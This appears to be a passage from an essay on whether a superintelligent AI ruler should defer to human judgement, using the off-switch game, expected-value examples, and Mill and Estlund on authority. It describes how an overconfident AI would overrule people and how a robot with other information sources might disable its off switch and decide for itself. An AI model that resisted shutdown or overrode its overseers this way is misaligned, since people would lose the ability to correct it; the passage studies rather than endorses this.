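Suppose the ruler thinks there is a 60% chance that releasing the treatment is worth 10 to its people and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring to the people has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because they will allow the release only if it is good. The ruler gains 4 by deferring, entirely because it is uncertain. At 99% confidence the gain falls to 0.1, and at 100% it disappears.

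The gain also depends on people choosing well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. If people choose wrongly with probability e, and the ruler thinks the release is good with probability p (at least 0.5), waiting is better than acting at once only when

e < 1 − p

The ruler should therefore defer only if it thinks people are less likely to be wrong than it is. If it is 60% confident that it is right, it would defer to people who are wrong 10% of the time, but if it is 99% confident, it would overrule them.

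Acting at once makes sense only if the ruler's confidence is justified. Suppose the ruler is 99% sure about decisions like this one but is right only half the time. Acting at once is then worth 0 on average, while waiting for people who are wrong 10% of the time is worth 4. The ruler would still act at once, because by its own estimate waiting would make things worse. If it had misunderstood what "good" meant, further study might only make it surer of the wrong answer.

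Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when people are imperfectly rational, only an uncertain robot will leave its off switch alone. Designers could make the ruler less certain than its evidence justifies, but in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations this reduced the value the robot produced, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

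A ruler has more reason to wait if it considers how long its mistakes would last. Suppose a wrong release would do 1,000 units of harm over 1,000 years, while a wrong refusal would do only 10 because people could soon reconsider it. If the ruler is 99% sure that release is good and people are wrong 10% of the time, waiting for people to decide would prevent an expected 0.01 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 9 units of harm and cause 0.99 × 0.1 × 10, or about 1. So a ruler this confident should still wait, though one with no doubt at all would act immediately.

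The model also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself. A superintelligence that could predict its subjects' opinions would have many such sources.

### Being right and having authority

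People may want to be able to object even to a ruler that is usually right. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that anyone who silences an opinion assumes their own infallibility. He considered the objection that governments already act on uncertain judgements when they collect taxes or go to war, so they should also be able to suppress opinions they are sure are harmful. Mill replied that acting on an opinion because it has survived every challenge is very different from assuming it is true in order to prevent challenges.

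Mill's most striking example is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom he considered one of the wisest and kindest rulers in history. Marcus Aurelius persecuted Christians because he sincerely believed their religion would break up society. Mill also denied that the truth always survives persecution. He wrote that the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and that the authorities put it down each time. A ruler that suppresses criticism can therefore cause a mistake to last centuries longer.

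Mill limited his argument to "a being with human faculties". A superintelligent ruler might think of every objection its subjects could make, and better ones, without letting anyone speak. That weakens Mill's argument more on factual questions than on questions of value, because the ruler would still assess the objections by its own values. But his argument supports only a right to be heard. A ruler could publish every criticism of its policy on births, answer each one, and keep the policy for 1,000 years.

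In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others what to do. He denies that this entitles them to rule, and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" On his view, a justification for political power must be acceptable to all qualified points of view. These include many mistaken views but exclude, for example, the view that one race has a right to rule others. Estlund argues that even if the pope knew God's will, that would not entitle anyone to force atheists to obey Catholic doctrine.

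Estlund still thinks accuracy matters, because if fairness were enough, a coin toss would be as good as an election. He compares democracy to trial by jury. A jailer should not free a convicted prisoner just because he disagrees with the verdict, but verdicts would have little moral force if juries did no better than chance.

In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), the economist Bryan Caplan objects that "because I know best" is a much better answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us". This reply is forceful when millions of lives are at stake, and part of Estlund's own theory may support it. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), Estlund argues that a government can have authority over people who never consented to it if refusing consent would have been wrong. An optimist could say that refusing a ruler that saves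 92 million lives a year would be wrong.

Estlund could answer that refusing is not wrong while reasonable people doubt that the ruler is the better judge. A long record of accurate forecasts might remove their doubts about the ruler's factual claims, but it would not remove their doubts about its view of how many people should be born. *Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's authority is justified only if people who obey the expert do not face much the same difficulties that the expert was supposed to solve. People who cannot tell which policy on births is right may find it just as hard to tell which AI to trust about it.

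Stone summarizes another reason to refuse AI rule, from Sean Donahue's paper *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy*. Donahue argues that the usual objections to rule by experts may not apply to AI, but that AI rule would still deny peoples the chance to achieve moral progress together. If a machine had abolished slavery, free citizens could not have taken credit for ending it. But an earlier end to slavery would surely have mattered more to the people they enslaved than who got the credit.
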